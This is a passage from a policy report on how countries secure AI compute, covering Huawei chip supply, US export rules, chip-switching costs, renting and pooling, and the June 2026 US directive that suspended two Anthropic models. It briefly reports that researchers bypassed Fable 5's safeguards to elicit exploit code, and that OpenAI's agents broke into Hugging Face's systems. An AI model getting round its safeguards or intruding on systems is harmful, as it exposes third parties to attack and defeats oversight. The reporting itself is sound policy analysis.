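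The comparison also depends on more than rated speed. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Tang and Tran (2026) report that analysts generally rate the H200 above Ascend chips for mature software, networking in large clusters and work done per watt. The gap narrows when a Chinese company tunes its whole system around the domestic chip.

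### How many Chinese chips are available for export

Huawei can't make enough chips even for China. In September 2026 its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that the company therefore had no plan to expand abroad "in a fully-fledged way". It supplies limited volumes to some countries where demand is particularly strong, but he didn't name them. Earlier that month, another senior executive had told new employees that Ascend chips should eventually run every AI model in China and beyond, according to *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* in The Straits Times.

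The Chinese AI company DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), these chips equal about 81,000 H100s, more than three times the capacity of Europe's largest supercomputer, JUPITER. Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, citing a tight supply of components.

Estimates of how many AI chips China makes vary. According to Tang and Tran, some researchers thought the H200 sales to China that BIS made possible in January 2026 could reach just under a million chips. That was more than twice their estimate of China's own output of comparable chips that year, which implies fewer than 500,000. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, used an older projection of 1.9 million Ascend chips in total over 2024 and 2025. The figures count different classes of chip, so they don't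 show a fall in production. Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 is a better guide to what a foreign buyer can expect.

The main bottleneck is manufacturing. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has struggled to increase production on its 7-nanometre process. According to CSIS, SMIC reached that level in 2022 with older machines by using several simpler exposures to make each fine pattern. Huawei is reportedly testing a Chinese version of the more advanced machines, with volume production planned for 2027. China surprised experts in 2022 and could do so again, but the new machine is still a prototype, so governments can't yet order chips made with it.

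Other Chinese designers have depended on foreign factories. Samsung makes chips for Kunlun, Baidu's AI chip unit. Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that TSMC and Samsung suspended some deliveries to Chinese customers because of the November 2026 rule. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that Chinese designers without US licences will mostly have to use 28- and 40-nanometre processes, with no high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Some will presumably turn to SMIC, where they will compete with Huawei for production lines.

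Most reports of Ascend chips abroad concern possible sales. Malaysia has come closest to a public purchase. In September 2026 it was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C, an older chip than the 950DT, for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million). As of 8 September, the government had not announced a supplier and the number of chips was unclear (Wang, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*). If it chose Huawei, Malaysia would be the first foreign government known to have officially chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. Huawei was also competing to build a data centre for Egypt's government. Its cloud chief said the company was considering deploying Ascend chips in Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

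The shortage matters less to a single government than to a whole region. A public cluster would need perhaps 5,000 chips, only 3% of the number DeepSeek plans to install, and Huawei has a reason to supply them because it leads a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese AI technology. But it couldn't supply many large projects. The first phase of one medium EU gigafactory would need about 49,500 950DTs, so ten such phases would probably take more than a year of China's production.

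### The American warning against using Ascend chips

In May 2025 BIS announced that using the Ascend 910C and some related chips anywhere in the world violated US export rules. It then softened this to a warning to companies worldwide that using them could violate the rules.

BIS presumes that someone broke US law when Huawei had these chips designed or made, because the work probably involved American software or equipment and lacked the necessary licence. US rules also forbid anyone who knows of such a violation from buying, installing or servicing the chips. A Malaysian ministry could therefore break US law by running one of these chips in Kuala Lumpur. The same reasoning probably applies to the later 950 series, which BIS didn't name, because its TPP of 8,000 is well above the 4,800 threshold for controlled chips.

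The United States would have trouble punishing a country that used only Chinese chips. Few countries do, because even a government that buys from Huawei usually has banks, universities and telecom companies that want Nvidia chips. In Malaysia, for example, a government purchase from Huawei could hurt private companies' license applications, because BIS weighs the government's cooperation when it licenses buyers there. Supporters of the purchase can answer that BIS may refuse those companies anyway, so the companies have less to lose than buyers in Poland.

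A country that relies on Huawei would also depend on China for repairs, updates and replacements. The best reply to this concern is that China and the United States are unlikely to cut off the same customer at the same time. But this helps only if the country keeps both Chinese and American chips and can move its work between them.

### Chips designed at home

Several countries have companies that design AI chips, most of them for narrower jobs than Nvidia's.

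| Designer | Chip | Main task | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuriosaAI, South Korea | RNGD | Running language models | TSMC |
| Rebellions, South Korea | ATOM | Running finished models | Samsung |
| Preferred Networks, Japan | MN-Core | Training and research on the company's own machines | TSMC |
| Axelera AI, Netherlands | Metis | Recognising images in cameras and machines | TSMC |
| SiPearl, France | Rhea1 | General supercomputing, alongside GPUs | TSMC |

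South Korea is the furthest along. In 2025 LG's AI laboratory approved the RNGD for running its Exaone models after several months of testing. SiPearl's chip would replace an imported part in European supercomputers, but it isn't an AI accelerator. India has many chip engineers, but most work for foreign companies, and at the start of 2026 the country apparently had no domestically designed AI chip for data centres in volume production.

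A country can replace Nvidia by designing its own chips, but other American companies are harder to replace. American companies supply most of the software that designers use to simulate a circuit and turn it into manufacturing instructions. According to CSIS, when Huawei lost access to parts of Google's Android, it could build a new phone system on open-source foundations, but it has to develop chip-design software almost from scratch. That includes layout algorithms and models of the manufacturing process that rest on decades of experience. A start-up in Seoul or Bangalore has far less money for this than Huawei.

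The factories that make advanced chips, including TSMC's and Samsung's, use American equipment. Japan is backing a new manufacturer, Rapidus, which aims to make 2-nanometre chips from 2027, but Rapidus licenses its process from IBM. Under the foreign direct product rule, the use of American equipment or process technology can bring the finished chip under US law.

### The November 2026 rule on foundries

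The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a more direct control over home-designed chips, through the factories that make them. It introduced this control in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) and tightened it in November 2026.

The control addresses a problem for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. A foundry often hands over dies that another company will package, so it may not know what the finished product will do. BIS therefore told foundries and packaging companies to presume that a processing chip is a controlled data-centre chip if it has enough transistors and comes from a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a newer one. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* and JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*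 list three ways to overcome the presumption:

- An approved or authorised designer certifies that the chip is below the controlled performance levels.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and certifies that the finished chip has fewer transistors than a set limit.
- An approved packaging company certifies the number of transistors.

The November rule withdraws the two transistor options if the designer or its ultimate parent is in country group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, according to the National Law Review summary. The rule also requires a licence for any destination when a foundry or packaging company supplies a controlled data-centre chip made for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised.

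If TSMC makes a powerful AI chip that an unapproved Malaysian start-up designed for Malaysian data centres, it needs a US licence to deliver the chip to the start-up. TSMC may need a licence even for a phone processor well below the controlled levels, because the start-up can no longer rely on a transistor count to show that its chip is harmless.

Approved designers are companies on a list kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has judged them unlikely to let chips be diverted. Authorised status is temporary. According to Holland & Knight, it is open only to designers headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in group A:1 or A:5, both lists of partner countries. Japan, South Korea and India are in A:5, so their designers can qualify. A rule BIS (2026) issued in April gives companies until 31 December 2026 to apply for approved status. After that date, applicants may count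 as authorised for 180 days. A Korean or Japanese designer that misses the deadline therefore appears likely to lose its authorised status in the new year.

Israel is in neither partner group, although, like Singapore, it had signed both the Pax Silica and the San Francisco declarations. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers without approved status. By country group alone, a designer in the United Arab Emirates, which joined A:5 in July, appears better placed than one in Israel.

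The presumption affects far more than AI, since phones, televisions and cars also use chips made with these processes. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had paused several shipments to designers inside and outside China while it checked their status. An unnamed source expected many Asian start-ups to suffer. TSMC hasn't confirmed the pause, and the Financial Times reported that BIS was expected to grant licences for consumer chips. The disruption may therefore be brief, but it shows that a designer in a third country can lose deliveries even if it sells nothing to China.

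Supporters of designing chips at home have a good argument in countries whose designers qualify for approved status. A Korean company with that status can have its chips made without the new licence, and Korea gains engineers and a supplier that will put local customers first. Korea also makes much of the high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia needs, so an American cut-off would harm American companies too. That memory probably protects Korea better than its AI chips do. Malaysia and Brazil have neither the favourable status nor comparable leverage, so designing chips at home does much less to secure their supply.

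### Nvidia's American rivals

AMD's MI325X has about a third more total processing performance (TPP) than Nvidia's H200. A government that buys from both companies can use the competition between them to get a better price or delivery date, and a defect in one company's chips won't make all its systems fail. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the fastest data-centre GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel year by year and found that AMD and Intel had narrowed the gap, but not enough to threaten Nvidia's dominance.

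Switching to either rival does not avoid export controls. A Malaysian company needs the same licence for AMD's chips as for Nvidia's, and both count towards the threshold for Chinese customers. Weaker American chips that need no licence are a poor substitute. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the best controlled chip at 23.6 times the performance of the best uncontrolled one under the earlier rules. Their figure falls to 3.54 times after the 2026 change in policy towards China, apparently because they count the H200 as available. The H200 still needs a licence for China, so the smaller figure applies only if BIS grants one.

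### What it costs to leave CUDA

A buyer that changes chips also has to change software. CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, and it includes libraries of ready-made routines for AI. Most developers describe a model in a general tool such as PyTorch instead of writing CUDA code themselves. PyTorch then calls routines tuned for a particular chip, so rival chips need their own routines. AMD offers a tool that translates much CUDA code, and Huawei has built a separate system called CANN.

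If a model uses only common operations, moving it to a new chip may only require changing some settings and testing the results. If developers have written special routines for speed, engineers have to rewrite and retune them for the new chip. They also have to check that small differences in rounding don't change the model's behaviour. Until engineers finish tuning, the new chip runs the model more slowly than its specifications suggest.

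For a large cluster, the lost speed can cost much more than the engineers who move the software. Take the national cluster of 10,000 H100-class GPUs described earlier, which costs about €300 million and €1.29 per used GPU-hour at 70% use. Suppose 20 engineers on €100,000 a year spend a year moving its software to new chips, which still run a fifth below their potential. The engineers cost €2 million. The lost speed is worth €60 million of hardware and raises the cost of an hour's full work to €1.61. This example rests on assumptions, but it shows why a discount on the chips may not cover the cost of the move. A small university group would lose little hardware value but may have nobody who can do the work.

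Running a finished model is easier to move to different chips than training a new one. A finished model does a fixed set of calculations and often fits in one server, so the operator can move one service, compare its answers with the old ones and switch back if they are wrong. Training involves more kinds of calculation and ties thousands of chips together for weeks, so a slow network or one failed chip can delay the whole run, and small errors can build up.

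According to The Straits Times, DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories still train largely on Nvidia chips but use more domestic chips to run their models. Huawei has trained its own Pangu models on its Ascend chips, so training on domestic chips is possible for a company that controls both the hardware and the software. A ministry running an open-weight model for its tax office has a much easier task, provided someone has already adapted that model to the chip.

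### Whether a weak alternative helps a buyer bargain

The strongest argument for Huawei's chips may be that a country can gain from them without relying on them, because the United States has a reason to offer better terms to a customer it fears losing to Huawei. In the clearest example, the Trump administration began working on a counterbid after Huawei tried to win the Egyptian government's data centre. The Emirates also had Huawei equipment to give up when they negotiated with the United States.

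China has used its own chips as leverage over imports. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing approved some purchases of foreign chips only if the buyer also bought Chinese ones under a "70:30" ratio. China can set such terms because it has a huge market and its own manufacturers. Egypt or Malaysia would have only a few thousand Huawei chips to bargain with, and Huawei might not deliver them.

Eric Xu's remarks about the shortage make a threat to switch to Huawei less believable, because American negotiators can read them too. The threat is more believable from a country that wants a modest public cluster to run existing models than from one planning a national training programme. Malaysia became subject to the November licence requirement despite its interest in Huawei, though there is no public evidence that the Huawei talks influenced that decision in either direction. Having an alternative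 supplier seems more likely to win a country attractive offers and financing, as in Egypt, than an exemption from the export rules.

### The figures that would settle the question

Huawei's deliveries to customers outside China would show more clearly than its total production whether other countries can rely on it, but Huawei doesn't publish them. If it exported about 50,000 950DTs a year, enough for the first phase of one medium gigafactory, and Chinese companies could still fill their own orders, a mid-sized country could base its plans on that supply. A few thousand a year would only be enough to support public services and provide some bargaining power. Chinese prices would give an early sign of export supply, because Huawei is unlikely to have many chips to spare while it can raise prices by 60% at home.

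For home-designed chips, the useful figures are the share of a country's AI work that runs on them and the number of licences BIS grants and refuses to foundries whose customers are neither approved nor authorised. If BIS grants nearly all these licences within weeks, the November rule is mostly paperwork for designers in Israel or Malaysia, but if decisions take months, a start-up could run out of money before it receives its first chips.

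Malaysia could be the first real test of buying Chinese chips. The result would depend on how many 910Cs were delivered and working a year later, and whether BIS kept licensing American chips for other Malaysian buyers in the meantime.

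## The case for renting, pooling and negotiating access instead of building

Supporters of this position argue that, for most countries, hardware on the scale of the leading AI companies costs more than it returns. They say a government should rent most of its compute or pay for access to finished models, and spend public money on people who can run and evaluate them. It should own only enough chips to keep essential services running. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives the most complete version of the argument. It is mainly about cyber security and access to American models, but most of its advice also applies to rented chips.

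### Why frontier hardware is a poor purchase

The cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, according to estimates that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. At that rate, a competitive training run that costs a government $100 million today would cost more than $1.2 billion in two years.

The computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, so a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions in 2026. A country that can wait a year or so therefore saves most of the training cost.

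*Sovereign AI* (2025) treats the choice as a budget problem. A government divides its spending among four areas, including compute and control over models. Each area has its own rate of capacity gained per dollar, which good institutions and experienced suppliers raise. A country with few engineers would get little from an extra dollar spent on chips, because it couldn't make full use of them.

A country that rents computing power mostly needs good networks. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), written with Bain & Company, concludes that a country relying on foreign partners needs its own fibre and mobile networks but no large-scale compute or storage. Networks generally need less power, water and scarce hardware than data centres, and a country can expand them in small steps. Singapore both rents and builds. It runs more than 70% of its eligible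 government systems on commercial clouds, but it also gave its national supercomputing centre S$270 million in 2024 for a new machine.

Renting can also avoid the need for an export licence. A Malaysian bank can rent controlled chips in Japan without the US licence its supplier would need to ship them to Malaysia, and the November 2026 control on data centres doesn't prevent this. Companies from arms-embargoed countries such as Iraq, Lebanon or Cambodia are in a much worse position, because a cautious operator may turn them away rather than track how much compute they use.

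### Six layers of protection

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend six measures that would fail in different ways, so a country that loses one still has the others. The dollar amounts in the table are their rough estimates, and they give no estimates for guarantees, pooling or basic security.

| Layer | Cost | Protects against | Leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated access guarantees | Little money, but possibly concessions on security, purchases or dealings with China | Refusal without warning or explanation | The country, if the supplier's government breaks its word |
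| Control over running models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of foreign models in essential services | Supply of replacement chips; work too large for the local servers |
| Open-weight models in reserve | Single-digit millions to adapt each model, plus the servers above | A developer or government switching off a closed model | Work that needs the best models |
| Pooled regional capacity | A share of a joint machine | The expense of small national clusters that stand idle | Members' access, if the host or another member obstructs it |
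| Talent | Tens of millions a year, including independent tests of models | Buying systems that nobody can judge or operate | The investment, if trained people emigrate |
| Basic security | Staff time and ordinary upkeep | The unpatched systems and weak passwords behind most intrusions | Access to models and chips, which it does nothing to restore |

The paper recommends that a guarantee include published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies, a remedy if access stops and a right to buy substitutes. None of the agreements described so far contains all of these. Even good terms may not reassure a buyer, as satellite navigation shows. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

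Organisations should also use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries. Two American suppliers protect a ministry if one goes bankrupt or has a technical failure, but the US government could cut off both with one order. In practice the second producer country would be China, and buyers would face the same American warnings and limits on Chinese technology as the Emirates and Malaysia did. Many governments will therefore choose two American companies and rely on an open-weight model if both are cut off.

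Basic security is the cheapest layer and probably the best value for cyber defence. Woodward and Rogoyski think a pound spent on it almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent on training models. That comparison is convincing for a power company worried about intruders, but it doesn't help a ministry that has lost its translation service.

### Open-weight models as a reserve

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. A government that has stored a copy can keep using it whatever the developer or the developer's government later decides. The government must store the copy on its own disks, because a download site or hosted service can shut down, just as the developer of a closed model can withdraw access.

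Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, as of 29 May 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index of model capability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The report puts the lag in October 2025 at around three months. The gap may have changed since Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its large open-weight model Kimi K3 in July.

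The gap is probably wider than four months on some work that matters to governments. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months for cyber tasks, close to the four to seven months that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July. In a test by the British and American governments on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers might not get that performance from them either.

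Public tests may also overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make Epoch's four-month gap nearly eight months. The same analysis warns that open models can also score too low, because testers often run them through outside hosting companies whose faults can reduce the scores.

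For translation, summaries or answering questions about tax rules, a delay of four or even eight months hardly matters. The larger danger is that new releases stop. Alibaba already offers some of its models, such as Qwen3-Max, only through its own service, and China could restrict future releases. In July 2026, the United States was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. A government could keep using a copy it had already stored, but if releases stopped for two years, even the latest model it had stored would be well over two years behind the best.

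Open model weights are also useless without chips to run them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a "Compute North" with chips for training, a "Compute South" with chips for running models, and a "Compute Desert" with no GPUs available. A reserve of open-weight models is realistic for the Compute South, but a country in the Compute Desert has to buy or share hardware before it can use one.

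### Hardware for 100,000 users

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, divided largely among 896 sub-networks called experts. It uses only 16 experts for each token, the word or piece of a word it produces at each step. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because any expert may be needed for the next token. The model file is 1.56 terabytes, according to the cloud company Spheron. Eight Nvidia H200s have 1.13 terabytes of memory in total and sixteen have 2.26, so the smallest practical H200 system has sixteen chips.

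SGLang's *Kimi K3*, the instructions for an open-source program that serves models to users, gives these minimum sizes for one running copy:

| Chip | Chips for one copy |
|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 or GB300 | 8 |
| AMD MI350X or MI355X | 8 |
| Nvidia B200 or H200 | 16 |
| Nvidia H100 | 32 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 series | 32 |

Moonshot itself recommends 64 chips or more. Extra chips leave more memory for users' conversations and let the system answer more people at once.

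Suppose a government wants to serve 100,000 civil servants. Each asks six questions in an eight-hour day, an answer averages 1,000 tokens, and the busiest period has twice the average demand. The system then has to produce about 42,000 tokens a second at its peak:

peak tokens per second = 2 × (100,000 × 6 × 1,000) ÷ 28,800 seconds

Memory speed is again the main limit. Eight B300s can read up to 64 terabytes a second, so one pass through Kimi K3 takes about 24 milliseconds. With 250 people waiting, each pass uses nearly every expert and gives each person one more token. At half its rated speed, the server makes about 20 passes and produces 5,000 tokens a second.

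Nine such servers would meet the peak. Adding one spare brings the total to 80 B300s, which would cost about €8 million at the price used earlier for a national cluster, €30,000 per H100-equivalent. Buildings, staff and electricity would cost extra.

The estimate depends heavily on how staff use the model. If they gave it long tasks to complete by itself and used ten times as many tokens, the government would need 84 servers before spares. The estimate also leaves out the computing needed to process what users submit, which would be substantial for people who work with long documents. The government would still probably need dozens or hundreds of chips rather than tens of thousands.

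A cheaper reserve is possible. *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the operators of the Bulgarian supercomputer Discoverer+, describes how to run Moonshot's earlier model on a single server with eight H200s. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's index, just below the 150 of GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in August 2025.

Running these models takes skilled people as well as chips. vLLM, another serving program, supported Kimi K3 on the day of its release, according to its own announcement, *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). But *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's account of installing the model on older chips, reports that vLLM had a memory fault while loading it and that the user had to use SGLang instead. A ministry should find such problems in a rehearsal. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regular tests in which security-critical services switch from a foreign model to the local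 one.

### How a regional pool works

A ministry whose 1,000 employees used Kimi K3 in the same way would need about 8% of one server at its busiest, but would have to buy a whole one. Several small countries can save money by sharing. Suppose five of them buy 2,000 H100-class GPUs for €60 million. The cluster provides about 17.5 million GPU-hours a year, so a country that pays a tenth of the price is entitled to 1.75 million.

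Members have to decide what happens to hours a country doesn't use. Fixed quotas are easy to understand, but they leave chips idle. If members can lend their unused hours, the cluster stays busier and each hour costs less, as in the earlier estimate for a national cluster.

Countries that share a cluster can lend each other capacity only if they are busy at different times. If they were cut off, they would all need the cluster at once, so each country's emergency share has to be large enough without borrowing. Pooling therefore saves a lot on research and everyday work, but less on emergency capacity.

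The country that hosts a shared data centre has more power over it than its share of the funding suggests. Its police can enter the building, its courts can order the operator to act, and its grid company can cut the power. Other members can reduce the risk by giving ownership to a joint body and keeping copies of their data and models elsewhere. A second site in another member country is safer still, but it costs more.

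The best-established example is EuroHPC JU, which allocates access to its supercomputers among the participating European states. It operates within the EU's shared laws and courts, which a pool in Southeast Asia or Africa wouldn't have. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite a supercomputer set up in India in 2026 with Emirati money and American chips. That arrangement suggests that one country can finance a supercomputer, another can host it and a third can supply the chips, though it is too new to show how the three would settle a serious dispute.

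American rules also affect where countries should put a shared cluster. Malaysia and Thailand would need a destination licence to put one in either country, but not in Japan. If Cambodia joined, the operator would have to track how much compute Cambodian companies used, wherever the cluster was, because the 12 million TPP threshold would apply to those companies.

### Digital embassies

A state with a digital embassy keeps data and computing equipment on another state's territory but under its own law. Estonia, which had suffered large cyberattacks in 2007, signed the first such agreement with Luxembourg in 2017. If its systems at home fail, Estonia can restore government records and essential registries from a secure site in Luxembourg. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

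The legal protection can take several forms. Estonia has a treaty that makes its premises inviolable, much like an embassy's. Bahrain passed a law that lets foreign states apply their own laws to designated cloud facilities, which is quicker because each guest country doesn't need a new treaty. A Saudi draft law distinguishes private hubs for a single guest country, extended hubs where a company and its customers work under the guest country's law, and virtual hubs where foreign workloads run under foreign law in shared facilities.

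The World Economic Forum says an agreement must also let the guest decide which data may leave the country and who may see them. The operator must separate the guest's systems from everyone else's, and the host must allow encryption that no intermediary has a key to. Both sides must rehearse emergencies, and the guest must keep a tested way to move its work elsewhere. The host should also promise not to take back capacity when its own demand rises.

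For a country with little land or expensive electricity, a digital embassy can be cheaper than building, and the country can pay for capacity as it needs it. The Emirati company G42 is offering digital embassies to foreign governments on those grounds, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026). Semafor also noted in January 2026 that the Saudi law was not yet in force and that few countries had adopted digital embassies.

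Estonia's digital embassy in Luxembourg is good evidence that a country can store records safely abroad, but weaker evidence that it can run AI there. The treaty between Estonia and Luxembourg doesn't bind the United States, so American rules would still apply to the chips in a digital embassy and to any American operator. A government that rents from G42 would also depend on G42's own access to chips, which US approval secures only until April 2027. Legal protection also doesn't prevent physical attacks, such as Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Emirates.

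### When rented access stops

The strongest objection is that rented access is the easiest kind to withdraw. In June 2026 a US order led the American developer Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, and customers generally had no contractual remedy. Shortages could also hurt renters without any political decision. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so small customers could face higher prices or limits on use.

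Supporters answer that the state should own the small part it can't do without. In the example above, 80 B300s and a stored copy of Kimi K3 would keep a language model available to 100,000 civil servants if every foreign provider left. Emergency services, hospitals and tax offices could get priority if demand rose. In a small example from July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

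A reserve of government-owned servers works for public services that governments have identified and tested in advance. Governments would have to buy the servers while they still can, and in Malaysia even 80 chips would need a licence. Advocates of renting who support such a reserve also accept part of the case for national ownership. Their remaining disagreement with advocates of building is mainly about size, since the reserve needs perhaps a few hundred chips and a medium EU gigafactory starts with 25,000 H100-equivalents.

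Woodward and Rogoyski call such a reserve "a floor, not parity". It would not replace the rented clusters that universities use to train models, or the closed models that private companies have built their products on. These users do most of the AI work in many countries, and they would have to find other suppliers or go without.

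## How likely a cut-off is and what it would do

A country without its own chip industry can lose compute in four ways. The US government can refuse or delay a chip licence, a provider can withdraw a cloud service or an AI model, a manufacturer can stop supplying software updates and spare parts, or an enemy can destroy the data centre. Licence delays have been common. Providers have withdrawn services less often, and usually briefly, but the withdrawals took effect within hours. A country that gets no new chips falls behind more slowly, over months and years.

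### Refused and delayed licences

Emirati buyers waited months for licences in 2025 even though both governments had agreed to the sales. They announced their AI framework in May, but the chip deal was still stalled in early October. InvestingLive's *Nvidia’s U.A.E. chip deal stalls over U.S. investment demands and China concerns* (2025), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied approval to Emirati investments in the United States that were still pending. Concerns about the UAE's links with China added to the delay. This account is second-hand, but The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) cites a US official who said approval came after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount.

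American operators got their licences first. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reports that in October BIS licensed several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American customers, including Oracle, to use in the UAE. Microsoft said it had received licences in September under "stringent" safeguards, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025). The Star describes the October licences as the first for the UAE under President Trump, so either both reports are about the same batch or one of the dates is wrong.

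G42 waited until 19 November, six months after the framework, for approval to buy Nvidia chips. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reports that the approvals for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Humain was approved for up to 35,000 chips, about 6% of the 600,000 it had said earlier that day it planned to buy.

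Even so, this was a large improvement. The rules in force from late 2023 presumed approval for exports to the Gulf states, but The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) reports that in practice the United States prohibited major GPU exports to them until the 2025 approvals. American officials feared that the chips would end up in China. "Prohibited" may overstate the legal position, but a presumption of approval is of little use to a buyer who can't get a large licence. These two years or so are probably the closest friendly countries have come to a chip embargo.

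The Gulf's access has since widened. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced approval of 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, more than eight times what G42 or Humain had received a year earlier. Up to 200,000 of them are for American-owned data centres. Four days before that announcement, BIS had imposed licence requirements on Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. The risk of refusal therefore depends heavily on the country and can change within a year.

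Approvals can also slow for reasons unrelated to the buyer. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes Gulf governments' concern that Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive that month would make Washington more reluctant to approve exports. Members of Congress used the upheaval to press for several chip-control bills. The concern looks exaggerated so far, since the Qatari approval came five days after the article and Nvidia soon reappointed Huang. But the episode does show a risk for countries that get nearly all their chips from one company.

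A delay reduces a buyer's share of the world's compute because other countries keep buying. If the world's compute grows 2.5 times a year, it grows by almost half in five months. Chips that arrive five months late then add only about 68% of the share they would have added on time, and chips that arrive a year late add 40%. Hindustan Times describes licensing for the American companies in the UAE as a laborious process that can take months and often runs late, so losses of this size were probably normal for buyers who needed a licence.

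### The June 2026 model directive

In June 2026 the US government cut off foreigners' access to two AI models that were already in service, both from the American developer Anthropic. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing for Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. Fable 5 was open to the general public, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to selected partners for defensive cyber security.

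| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department sends its directive, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 becomes available again to users worldwide |

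The directive was an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular company without changing the published rules. Woodward and Rogoyski write that it required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that this included foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for Americans as well.

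Customers who used the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic rather than on the platforms. A ministry that had bought access from two cloud companies would therefore have lost those models through both. Some businesses' automated work stopped halfway through a task.

The outage was less severe than "worldwide withdrawal" suggests. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. Customers whose software could switch models could have resumed work the same evening. The 19-day outage is alarming mainly because it began so quickly and customers had no way to foresee it.

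They also can't easily tell how to avoid another cut-off. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the directive to a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, and it trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic has an interest in this account, and the government's letter remains secret. Tech Policy Press mentions a different explanation, from a single source, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

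Foreign partners waited longer than American ones for Mythos 5. When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic had restored it only to the approved US organisations and was still coordinating with the government about international partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Future restrictions may therefore keep the best models from most foreign customers from the start. This would be less disruptive than a sudden withdrawal but could last longer.

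The directive did not cover hardware, so a data centre in Jakarta or Warsaw could still run other models on its Nvidia chips. The episode matters for countries that rent GPUs abroad because BIS could try to use the same kind of letter to restrict a cloud company's sales to foreign customers.

### Suspended cloud services

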